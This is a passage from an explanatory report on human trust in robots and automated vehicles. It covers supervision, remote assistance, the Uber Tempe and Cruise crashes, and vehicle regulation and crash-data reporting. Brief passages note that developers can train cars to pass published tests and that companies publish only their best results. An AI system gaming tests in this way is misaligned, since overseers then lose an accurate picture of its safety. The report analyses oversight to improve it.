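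Much of the evidence on partly automated cars comes from interviews. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Nordhoff and colleagues found persistent mismatches between how safe drivers felt and how much trust was appropriate. According to the paper, drivers relied too much on the system and intervened late partly because they couldn't see how it reached its decisions. In a separate study, 26 professional safety drivers described braking, steering or taking over early because they expected trouble. Interviews can reveal reasons like these, but they can't provide an over-reliance rate because nobody recorded how often the car was wrong.

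*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) used a driving simulator to test whether drivers would stop relying on automation that failed. In every automated trial, the system silently steered towards a collision with a motorcycle. Because the system always fails, this design can't measure under-reliance, and drivers may come to expect the failure. A hospital testing how its staff rely on a robot should mix staged errors with a larger number of ordinary trips.

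### What the remedies achieve

Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no explicit effect. Given these results, a supplier can't assume that a warning or an explanation will help, though the interventions were too varied to tell which kind is best.

**Disclosing limitations.** Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in Britain to judge an AI system that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin. Each person first got one of five introductions to the system. The most candid explained that slightly rotating or blurring a picture, or changing its brightness, could greatly change the prediction. Each person then rated 15 predictions, and the researchers compared these ratings with how well the system had done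 on those pictures.

The candid introduction had a small and inconsistent effect. Trust ratings differed significantly between it and the least informative introduction in only three of six comparisons. Showing people good or bad examples made no reliable difference. On average, the choice of introduction explained about 3% of the variation in calibration, while the set of 15 pictures explained about 31%.

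Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people experience matter more than what they read beforehand. They may be right, but the 31% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Someone who learns nothing and rates every prediction at 70 will be well calibrated on a set where the system is right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on one where it is right half the time. The set of pictures explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. The study also found no improvement in calibration over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because they didn't know the correct diagnoses.

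**Showing confidence.** A confidence score helps if it is low when the system is wrong. Suppose the robot flags 15 of its 100 recommended routes as doubtful, and 8 of the 10 bad routes are among them. A nurse who rejects every flagged route still accepts 2 of the 10 bad routes, an over-reliance rate of 20%, and rejects 7 of the 90 good ones, an under-reliance rate of about 8%. If the flags were random, she would accept about 85% of the bad routes and reject about 15% of the good ones. Engineers therefore need to test the score before anyone sees it. Even a good score may have a limited effect, since Ventura and colleagues report earlier evidence that the accuracy people observe often influences them more than the accuracy or confidence a system states.

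People also treat agreement between systems as a sign of confidence. In the question-answering study, teams switched to a correct AI answer 82% of the time when two AIs agreed on it, but only 45% when the AIs disagreed. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

Explanations can increase trust without reliably improving decisions, according to the research that Ventura and colleagues summarise. One possible reason, suggested by the question-answering study, is that the features of an explanation that increase people's trust differ from those that predict a correct answer. In *Who Should I Believe?*, people overtrusted the healthcare robot whether it communicated with low or high transparency. Making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's is more promising, and has reduced over-reliance in controlled studies. This takes time, so it is practical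 for a nurse choosing a route but not for a visitor with a robot coming towards her.

In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) propose that new users experience a robot's limits during supervised early sessions. They haven't measured the effect, but the evacuation and melanoma studies suggest how to run such a session. The robot should fail at the task users will rely on it for, because the evacuees disregarded a failure from a different task. The trainer should also tell users each time whether the robot was right, feedback that participants in the melanoma study never got. For example, a nurse could predict whether the robot will notice a dummy on the floor in dim light, watch what happens, and then try again with the lights on.

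The hospital can check whether the training worked by staging errors during later deliveries. To show with 95% confidence that staff follow fewer than 10% of the robot's errors, it would need to stage 29 errors and find that staff followed none of them. It should also count the good recommendations that staff reject, since a frightening first session could lead them to carry everything by hand.

### Appearance, manners and names

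A robot's appearance and manner can change how much people trust it without changing what it can do. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites evidence that politeness, speech and humanlike faces tend to increase trust. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) reports that people may trust a robot that pays attention to them even when it is wrong. It is less clear whether appearance also affects what people do in danger. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from Wagner's laboratory, described the effect of humanlike form on evacuees as still speculative.

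A robot's apology can also raise trust without making the robot more reliable. In the construction-style experiment, an expressive apology made people feel better about working with the robot but only partly restored their belief in its reliability. In Wagner's simulated evacuations, a robot that had taken a slow route could win back some people's trust with an apology or a promise, depending on when it gave the message. Regaining trust this way is useful if engineers have fixed the fault, but otherwise it encourages people to rely on a robot that is just as likely to fail again.

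Pagliarani and colleagues recommend matching a robot's appearance to its abilities, because people form expectations before they see it do anything. A humanoid with hands looks able to catch a falling patient. If it can't, a plainer body might prevent more accidents than a warning in the manual. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) similarly advises designers not to overstate what a robot can do, and suggests showing people what the robot detected and why it responded.

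A product's name can also raise expectations. According to Lee and See, trust in a machine can rest on its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. Participants could read the robot's purpose in its label, "Emergency Guide Robot", and the researchers concluded that participants seemed willing to believe in this purpose after seeing the robot make mistakes. But every robot had the label, so the experiment can't show how much difference it made. "Full Self-Driving" is a misleading name for a system that needs a driver's supervision, but the Tesla interviews were with people who already used the system, so they can't show how those people would have treated it under another name. To find out, researchers could describe the same system to two groups under different names and compare how they supervise it.

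Driverless cars also have very different records. Waymo's cars have crashed much less often than human drivers on city streets, so people who distrust all driverless cars are too pessimistic about Waymo there. But trusting all of them means relying on companies that don't publish their mileage, and it would have meant trusting Waymo as much in a freeway construction zone as on city streets.

### Whether trust is the right target

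Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that designers have become too preoccupied with calibrating trust. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI system recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust was well calibrated about distance, but the choice should have depended on which path was safer in a storm.

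Benk and Sokol point out that, instead of trusting the system, the hiker could have dealt with the uncertainty by waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced. Calibration assumes that the system can be compared with a correct answer, and that people have already settled the goals and the options. Benk and Sokol accept these assumptions for well-defined problems but not for many of the decisions in which people now use AI. They want systems that help people work out what the decision is.

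People have to decide when to rely on a machine, and they need some form of trust to do it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for people to understand fully. Almost everyone who meets a robot with learned components is in that position. Many decisions about robots also have a correct answer. A visitor who has to judge whether a robot will stop, for example, soon finds out whether the judgment was right. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore include support for appropriate reliance in their definition of a trustworthy robot, and they extend that support to bystanders.

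*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, as well as out of trust, so a change in trust may not produce a matching change in behaviour. A hospital that wants fewer accidents involving a robot should measure which of the robot's errors its staff follow, and treat trust as one of several possible causes.

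Benk and Sokol's objection applies better to the nurse. Suppose the robot predicts that it will deliver a blood sample in 12 minutes, and she is right to believe it. If the patient is deteriorating and a porter could get there in four minutes, she relies on the prediction appropriately but is still wrong to use the robot. Her mistake would not count towards any over-reliance score, because the robot's output was correct.

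## What human supervision adds

Hospitals and robotaxi companies pay people to supervise their machines, so users aren't the only ones deciding when to rely on them. Supervisors watch a machine or respond when it signals for help, and they step in when something goes wrong. They can prevent injuries, but anyone who counts on them needs evidence about the supervisors as well as the machine.

### Watching a machine and trusting it

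If a porter walked behind the delivery robot on every trip, holding a stop button, many philosophers would deny that the hospital trusts the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, perhaps past some threshold, the more you monitor and constrain people, the less you trust them. Baier put it more strongly in a 2013 passage that Ferrario quotes, writing that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits".

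Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, build a definition of trust in AI on this idea. You have simple trust in a system if you are willing to rely on it, and plan to, without gathering more information about whether it can do the job. A system is trustworthy if its properties give you good reasons to rely on it in that way. Ferrario and Loi (2022) relax the definition of trust to allow a little monitoring.

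On this definition, the porter seems to replace justified trust, because if he can stop every mistake, the hospital needs little evidence that the robot is reliable. But he can also supply that evidence. Ferrario and colleagues point out that people can trust a system now even if they have checked it before, and Ferrario adds that monitoring can give people reasons to monitor less next time. If the porter records every time he has to press the button, six months of his notes might justify sending the robot out alone. Until then, the hospital's managers are trusting the porter, whom they don't monitor, instead of the robot.

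The definition can make ordinary caution look like distrust. A hospital with excellent evidence about its robot might still keep the porter because an injury would be so serious. Ferrario therefore lets trust depend on confidence as well as monitoring. A doctor whose hospital requires him to keep checking a medical AI can still come to trust it more as he learns how well it works.

### How many failures a supervisor stops

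A supervisor needs skill as well as the information, time and authority that *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists. The porter has to see, early enough to act, that the robot is heading for a patient on the floor. He has to know when stopping would make things worse, such as when someone is leaning on the cabinet. He also needs the authority to halt an urgent delivery without getting into trouble.

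A simple formula shows how much risk remains:

share of failures that get through = 1 − (share noticed × share of those corrected in time)

If a supervisor notices 70% of failures and corrects 80% of those in time, he stops 56% and the other 44% get through. If failures are so rare that his attention drifts and he notices only 30%, then 76% get through, even if he still corrects 80% of the ones he notices.

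A better robot can therefore make patients slightly less safe. Suppose the robot fails on 100 of every 10,000 trips, and an alert porter lets 44 of those failures through. An update cuts the failures to 60, but because they are now rarer, the porter becomes less alert and notices only 30% of them. He doesn't manage to stop all of those he notices, so about 46 get through.

### Why good automation is hard to supervise

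The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine's work. They also leave people whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which often includes the hardest parts. Operators who rarely do a job by hand lose the skill, yet they must take over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

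She also drew on research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to do several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automatic system handled the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about 80% when it kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only task, they missed few failures. A hospital that asks a nurse to watch a robot during her other work should therefore expect her to miss more failures than she would if watching it were her only task.

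Someone who notices a problem still needs time to take over. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels 54 metres in that time. Some drivers take much longer. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reported times from about 2 to 26 seconds in a simulator experiment without emergencies.

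### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

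| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at 44 miles per hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, discarding her earlier movements each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
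| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 miles per hour | Turns the wheel |

The operator streamed a video throughout the trip and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency among the contributing factors.

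The Uber operator had the authority to brake, and the investigators found no fault with her experience or her knowledge of the system. But Uber's design gave her almost no information or time. Engineers had programmed the car to suppress hard braking for one second because they feared false alarms. They relied on the operator to brake instead, but the car didn't tell her when the suppression began. To prevent the crash, she had to spot the pedestrian without the car's help.

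Uber had also weakened the supervision. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and given the remaining operator the extra job of noting events on a tablet. Uber was relying on the operators rather than the car. Its best evidence of whether they were reliable came from a camera pointed at the operator in each car, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

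The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between radars. When Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. These changes should help, although a camera can't detect whether a driver facing the road is paying attention to it.

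### What remote staff can do for a robotaxi

A driverless car can get help from a person in an office. In remote assistance, that person gives information or advice while the car's software keeps driving. In remote driving, or teleoperation, the person steers and brakes. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff, and they described different arrangements.

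Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, lets its staff advise a truck but not drive it. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says a truck that gets no answer should still be able to do something safe, such as pull off the freeway. Tesla's letter says its staff may drive a car directly as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo's staff answer questions and suggest paths around obstacles, though the car can reject a suggested path. They also have a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 they had used it only in training.

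Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Nobody could watch 43 cars at once, so the agents answer questions from the cars instead. A free agent answers each question within seconds and then moves on to another car. The software has often resolved the difficulty before the answer arrives.

This arrangement avoids Mackworth's problem because agents don't spend hours watching a screen for rare events. But an agent can help only if the car's software flags a difficulty, and software that misclassifies a closed construction zone as an open road may never flag it.

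Remote agents can also make things worse. On 12 January 2026, a month after Waymo's recall over school buses, one of its empty cars correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though it did not crash.

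Waymo says that its cars reject unsafe suggestions. That is easier to believe when a supervisor suggests a path, which the software can check against its sensor data, than when a supervisor answers a question from the software. The formula for failures that get through leaves out cases where a supervisor makes a safe situation dangerous, so a company should count those too.

### Delays, queues and undisclosed numbers

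*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the delays companies reported in sending information one way. The average ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Waymo's delay was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up half of its remote workforce. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

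The office treats Waymo's overseas staff as an unnecessary risk, partly because of the longer delay. When an agent is advising the car, that extra tenth of a second matters less than the time the agent needs to think. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds but nearly 80 metres in the five seconds an agent might take to read and answer a question. The Austin mistake was also made by an agent in an American office, while the car was standing still.

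Queues can cause much longer delays. If 1,000 cars requested help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, Waymo's 70 agents would need about seven minutes to reach the last car. Something like this happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the lights were out, but that a surge in requests for confirmation created a backlog and added to congestion. One agent for every 43 cars may be far too few when all the cars have the same problem, even if it is plenty on an ordinary day.

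All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff help. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen and that the raw number isn't very informative, since the software resolves most requests on its own. That is a reason to publish both the number of requests and the share in which an agent's answer changed what the car did. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much the service depends on its staff.

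### Remote operators in the home

Home robots need closer help, because a person can't guide a robot through folding a shirt with yes-or-no answers. In October 2025, the robot maker 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot. When NEO can't do a chore by itself, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it. When Joanna Stern tried NEO for the Wall Street Journal, a remote operator controlled everything she saw it do (*I Tried the Robot That's Coming to Live With You. It's Still Part Human*, 2025).

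Each operator can control only one robot at a time, and delay matters more than it does for advice. If signals take a quarter of a second each way, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres before a correction can arrive, even if the operator reacts instantly. The operator also sees only what the cameras show, so a toddler behind the robot may go unnoticed. The robot therefore needs its own limits on speed and force even while a person is in control.

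### What a supervised record shows about a machine working alone

Loading a dishwasher by remote control shows that a robot's arms and hands are good enough for the job, but not that its software could do it. Safety records have the same problem whenever a supervisor can step in.

Suppose the home robots in the earlier example complete their 30 million hours without a serious injury, but under human supervision. The limit of one serious injury in 10 million hours then applies to the robot and supervisor together. The larger the share of dangerous failures the supervisors stopped, the less this record shows about the robot alone. If they stopped 56% of the failures that would have caused serious injuries, the limit for the robot alone is about one in 4.4 million hours. If they stopped 95%, it is one in 500,000 hours.

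Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but their software had no provision for pedestrians who cross in the middle of a block. Operators told investigators that they sometimes met people crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber trained them for it. Whenever an operator braked for such a person, the trip ended safely but did not show what the car would have done on its own.

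A company can recover some of the missing evidence by recording every intervention and simulating what would have happened without it. The simulation is only as accurate as its predictions of how other people would have moved. Staged errors can test a porter's supervision as well as a nurse's, and the extra failures may keep the porter alert.

Waymo's crash record comes from cars with nobody at the wheel, so it is much better evidence about driving without a supervisor on board. But remote staff supported those cars, and the record doesn't show how safe the cars would be if each agent had to serve 200 of them.

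### Hazards too fast for a person

A supervisor can prevent an injury only if the time to notice, decide and act, plus any connection delay, is shorter than the time before the harm. At 1.2 metres per second, the delivery robot takes 1.25 seconds to reach the visitor who steps out 1.5 metres ahead of it. If a remote operator needs one second to react and the connection adds 150 milliseconds each way, the stop command arrives after 1.3 seconds, which is too late even if the robot could stop instantly.

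In Tempe, the car detected the emergency when the pedestrian was about 22 metres away. At the braking rate police measured for that car and road, it needed about 21 metres to stop, so a machine that braked fully at once might just have stopped in time. A person who took half a second to react to a warning at that moment would have hit her at about 27 miles per hour, and one who took a full second, at about 40. Uber relied on a person to respond at a point when only an automatic system could have braked in time.

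Waymo says in its letter that its remote staff aren't there to help avoid collisions. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan called emergency services after the Santa Monica collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

People can do more about hazards that develop over minutes. A porter can move a robot parked in front of a fire door, and a ward manager can keep it off the children's ward during a costume party.

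## Who checks the evidence: regulators, standards and independent researchers

The supervisors who see many of a robot's mistakes usually work for the company that makes or runs it, as do the engineers who test it and write its safety case. Even if they are honest, the company can make the robot look better than it is by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 80%, and its maker runs the same 50-trial test ten times. If the maker publishes only the best result, the published rate will be about 88% on average, even though every trial was genuine.

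Companies also choose their own benchmarks. Waymo's figure for human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times the one the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used, and each had reasons for its choice. Companies can also withhold data that outsiders need, as Waymo's competitors do with their mileage. An outside checker can deal with these problems by setting the test and benchmark in advance and demanding the raw records, but still depends on the company to report truthfully what happened on the road.

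### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, based on an agreement in which Cruise accepted responsibility. The Cruise car ran over the woman and stopped. Because it didn't detect that she was underneath, it tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet.

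The next morning, Cruise employees held a video call with NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator. Their spoken summary left out the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a report that had to describe events before, during and after the crash, but it also omitted the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but didn't correct the written account then or in another report ten days after the crash.

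NHTSA therefore had the evidence almost from the start, but the written record, which researchers mainly work from, was false. Anyone who read only Cruise's description would have blamed the crash on the human driver. Cruise left out the part that showed a fault in its own system, which had carried out a manoeuvre intended to make the situation safer.

California revoked Cruise's permit and the company temporarily stopped all operations, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Liedtke (2024) reported in January that the Justice Department was investigating. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million that September, and in November the company agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. Under a three-year agreement with prosecutors, it also had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise doesn't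 comply.

The two fines totaled $2 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permit hurt Cruise more, because a robotaxi company can't carry passengers without one. A regulator has more power over a company if it can quickly withdraw permission to operate than if it can only impose fines.

### Who sees the evidence and who decides

The main sets of rules differ in what a maker must show and in whether anyone outside the company has to look at it:

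| Rules | Evidence required | Who sees it | Who decides | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving | A safety case, tests, and an account of how the company manages safety | The approval authority | The approval authority, before sale | Monitoring and reports after launch |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence that the car drives as safely as a careful and competent human | The government | The transport secretary, before use as a self-driving car | An incident, or a breach of the conditions |
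| EU Machinery Regulation | A risk assessment and technical file | An outside assessor for some learned safety functions; otherwise authorities that ask | The assessor or the maker | A substantial change, or evidence of danger |
| US federal rules | Compliance with equipment standards, which don't cover driving ability | NHTSA, if it asks | The maker | A defect investigation or recall |
| California's permits | An application and a testing record | State agencies | State agencies | An unreasonable risk, or misleading information |

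The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts is a regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and the other is a technical regulation that countries with different systems can adapt. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a safety management system among the requirements, which is an organised way for the company to find and control risks throughout a vehicle's life. According to a UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on this system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on pass-or-fail tests.

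This approach suits a technology that nobody can specify completely, but its effectiveness depends heavily on who reviews the safety case. Countries that apply the UN regulation generally accept one another's approvals, so a carmaker could take its case to the authority least able to question it. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs may narrow the differences between authorities by explaining how to judge whether a simulation is credible and which occurrences a maker must report. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

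Britain's Automated Vehicles Act holds self-driving cars to the standard of a careful and competent driver. This is more demanding than matching the average driver's record, but harder to check. The Act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Government inspectors can investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame. In 2025 ministers aimed to introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027 and planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

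The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside assessment when a component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. A hospital robot that relies on a learned person detector to avoid people may therefore need an outside assessor, but its maker may be able to assess it alone if the robot relies on a laser scanner instead and uses the detector only to plan smoother routes. This gives makers a reason to choose safeguards that don't depend on recognising people. However, lawyers can argue about whether "self-evolving" covers a detector that stops learning after its initial training.

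The AI Act of 2024, as first passed, added requirements for data, record-keeping and human oversight for AI that performs safety functions in products needing outside assessment. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. Road vehicles mostly come under separate approval rules.

**The United States.** American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which concern equipment. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive. Required stopping distances would stay the same, but NHTSA treats whether a car brakes at the right moment as a separate matter. Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026)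 describes an October proposal that also concerned equipment, including cyan lights.

NHTSA plans to test driving too. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" and finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants the tests to be objective enough that a maker can know for certain whether its vehicle passes. Such tests are fair to makers and hard to fudge, but developers can also train for them, so a car that stops for a school bus in ten published scenarios may still drive past one in an eleventh that wasn't published.

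In June NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme proposed under President Biden. Covington reports that industry comments suggested few companies would join, while safety advocates thought a voluntary programme wouldn't be comprehensive enough. The American delegation supported the UN technical regulation, but the regulation will have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA makes its own rule.

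### The American bills that would require a safety case

The BUILD America 250 Act would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for driverless trucks. Makers would have to show in a safety case that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May (Peters, Fischer and Orozco Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The full House had taken no further action by late July (Fischer, Peters and colleagues, 2026, *DOT Secretary Duffy Reiterates Surface Transportation Reauthorization Priorities*).

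The SELF DRIVE Act would cover automated vehicles more generally and, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), would be the first federal statute dedicated to their safety. It would require a safety case for each version of the driving system, supporting the maker's conclusion that the system presents no unreasonable risk (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). But the maker would have to give the safety case to NHTSA only on request. Writing it might help the company's engineers find mistakes, but it wouldn't provide an outside check unless someone outside the company read it.

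The bill would also stop states from banning the sale of a system whose maker has developed such a case. A state could therefore lose that power because of a document that NHTSA had never read. In testimony by Brooks (2026), the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns" about the bill's assertion of federal authority. Fifty different sets of vehicle rules would be impractical, as supporters can argue, but a single national decision would be better justified if NHTSA reviewed the evidence.

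The bill advanced in February by 12 votes to 11, and its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). In June, Peters and colleagues reported that the responsible committee still had no bipartisan consensus on it. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

### Standards for machines with no driver to match

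Regulators can compare a robotaxi with human drivers, but they have no similar benchmark for a humanoid robot that lifts people, because nobody publishes how often hospital porters drop patients. Robot makers rely more on technical standards, which mostly cover what the machine can physically do.

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, last revised in 2025, requires makers and installers to show, for example, that the robot stops when it should and that the stop function is unlikely enough to fail. For robots that work next to people, they also have to limit the force of contact. The limit for steady force on a hand is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms.

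Such limits are useful for robots with learned behaviour because they can remain in force whatever the network commands. But a robot pressing a knife against someone's hand could do serious harm with far less than 140 newtons. The standard requires the people installing the robot to consider sharp tools in their risk assessment, but it doesn't give them a test that shows whether a learned policy will move a knife towards a child.

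ISO's draft standard 25785-1 addresses robots that stay upright only through active control, including two-legged humanoids. An ordinary emergency stop can make these robots fall over. Testers can push such a robot or disable a sensor and see what happens. But if the robot learned to balance through training, 50 recoveries from pushes on a flat floor are weak evidence that it would recover from a push on a wet ramp. The draft concerns industrial workplaces, so it would not settle what a humanoid may do in a kitchen.

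Aviation regulators have paid more attention to machine learning itself. In guidance updated in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component must work, show that the data represent those conditions, and keep the final test data separate from the training data. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not models that continue learning in service. Developers still have to work out how to show that a model will almost never fail on new inputs.

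A hospital can therefore treat a certificate that a robot meets a standard as evidence about forces, brakes and stops. The hospital needs other evidence, preferably from its own wards, about whether the robot will detect a patient on the floor.

### Crash data that outsiders can use

The federal database of automated-vehicle crashes exists mainly to help NHTSA find defects, and it does. In May 2026 the agency opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer operating in Texas, after reviewing the company's crash reports and footage of several incidents. Covington reports that the crashes raised doubts about how Avride's cars changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and to stationary objects partly blocking the lane. The database is much less useful for calculating how safe a company's cars are.

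An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 fixed some problems with NHTSA's crash-reporting rules. Companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes and can report others monthly. Less severe crashes have to be reported only if they cause a minimum amount of property damage, and several companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information. NHTSA explains that any crash in which a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist must still be reported, however little damage it causes.

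The new threshold should save researchers a lot of work, since Teoh and colleagues had to set aside 78% of the 736 crashes they examined as too minor. The comparison with human drivers is still inexact. IIHS points out that a light bump can break a robotaxi's expensive sensors and so exceed a damage threshold that the same bump to an ordinary car would not. The change also complicates comparisons over time, because if a company reported half as many crashes after June 2025, it might be driving better, or fewer of its minor crashes might meet the threshold.

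The amendment didn't require companies to report their mileage. Teoh and colleagues want monthly mileage reports to be compulsory, with separate figures for each location and for supervised and driverless operation. A national total can mislead when a company shifts its driving between locations. Suppose a company's cars crash once per million miles in one city and three times per million in another. If the second city's share of its mileage rises from 10% to 50%, its overall rate rises from 1.2 to 2 crashes per million miles, even though its driving hasn't got worse in either city. The SELF DRIVE Act would require only quarterly totals, including miles driven in paid service, and the requirement would expire five years after NHTSA issued the rule.

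They also propose marking one primary record for each crash. Researchers now have to find and remove duplicates by hand. The identifier should belong to the crash, not the company or car, because two robotaxis can hit each other, as Cruise cars did in April and May 2023.

The record should also show who or what was driving at impact. Companies must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds, so a person may have taken over before the crash. Teoh and colleagues found that the automation wasn't engaged in 107 of 977 incidents. They also want the database to separate remote driving from remote advice. If a remote employee steered the car into a wall, the crash would be evidence about the employee and the connection, not the software's driving.

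Companies had redacted at least part of nearly all the written descriptions, and some entirely. Teoh and colleagues suggest banning complete redaction. They also suggest using standard codes for damage, such as "scratched bumper" or "broken glass", because "minor damage" is too vague. With these changes, researchers could calculate crash rates as soon as new data came out, instead of spending months reading descriptions.

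A better form wouldn't have stopped Cruise from omitting the dragging. NHTSA would also need to compare written reports with video, at least for every serious crash. It could check a random sample of the rest. If it checked 10% of them, a company that falsified one report would probably escape detection, but one that falsified 20 would have only a 12% chance of escaping.

### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

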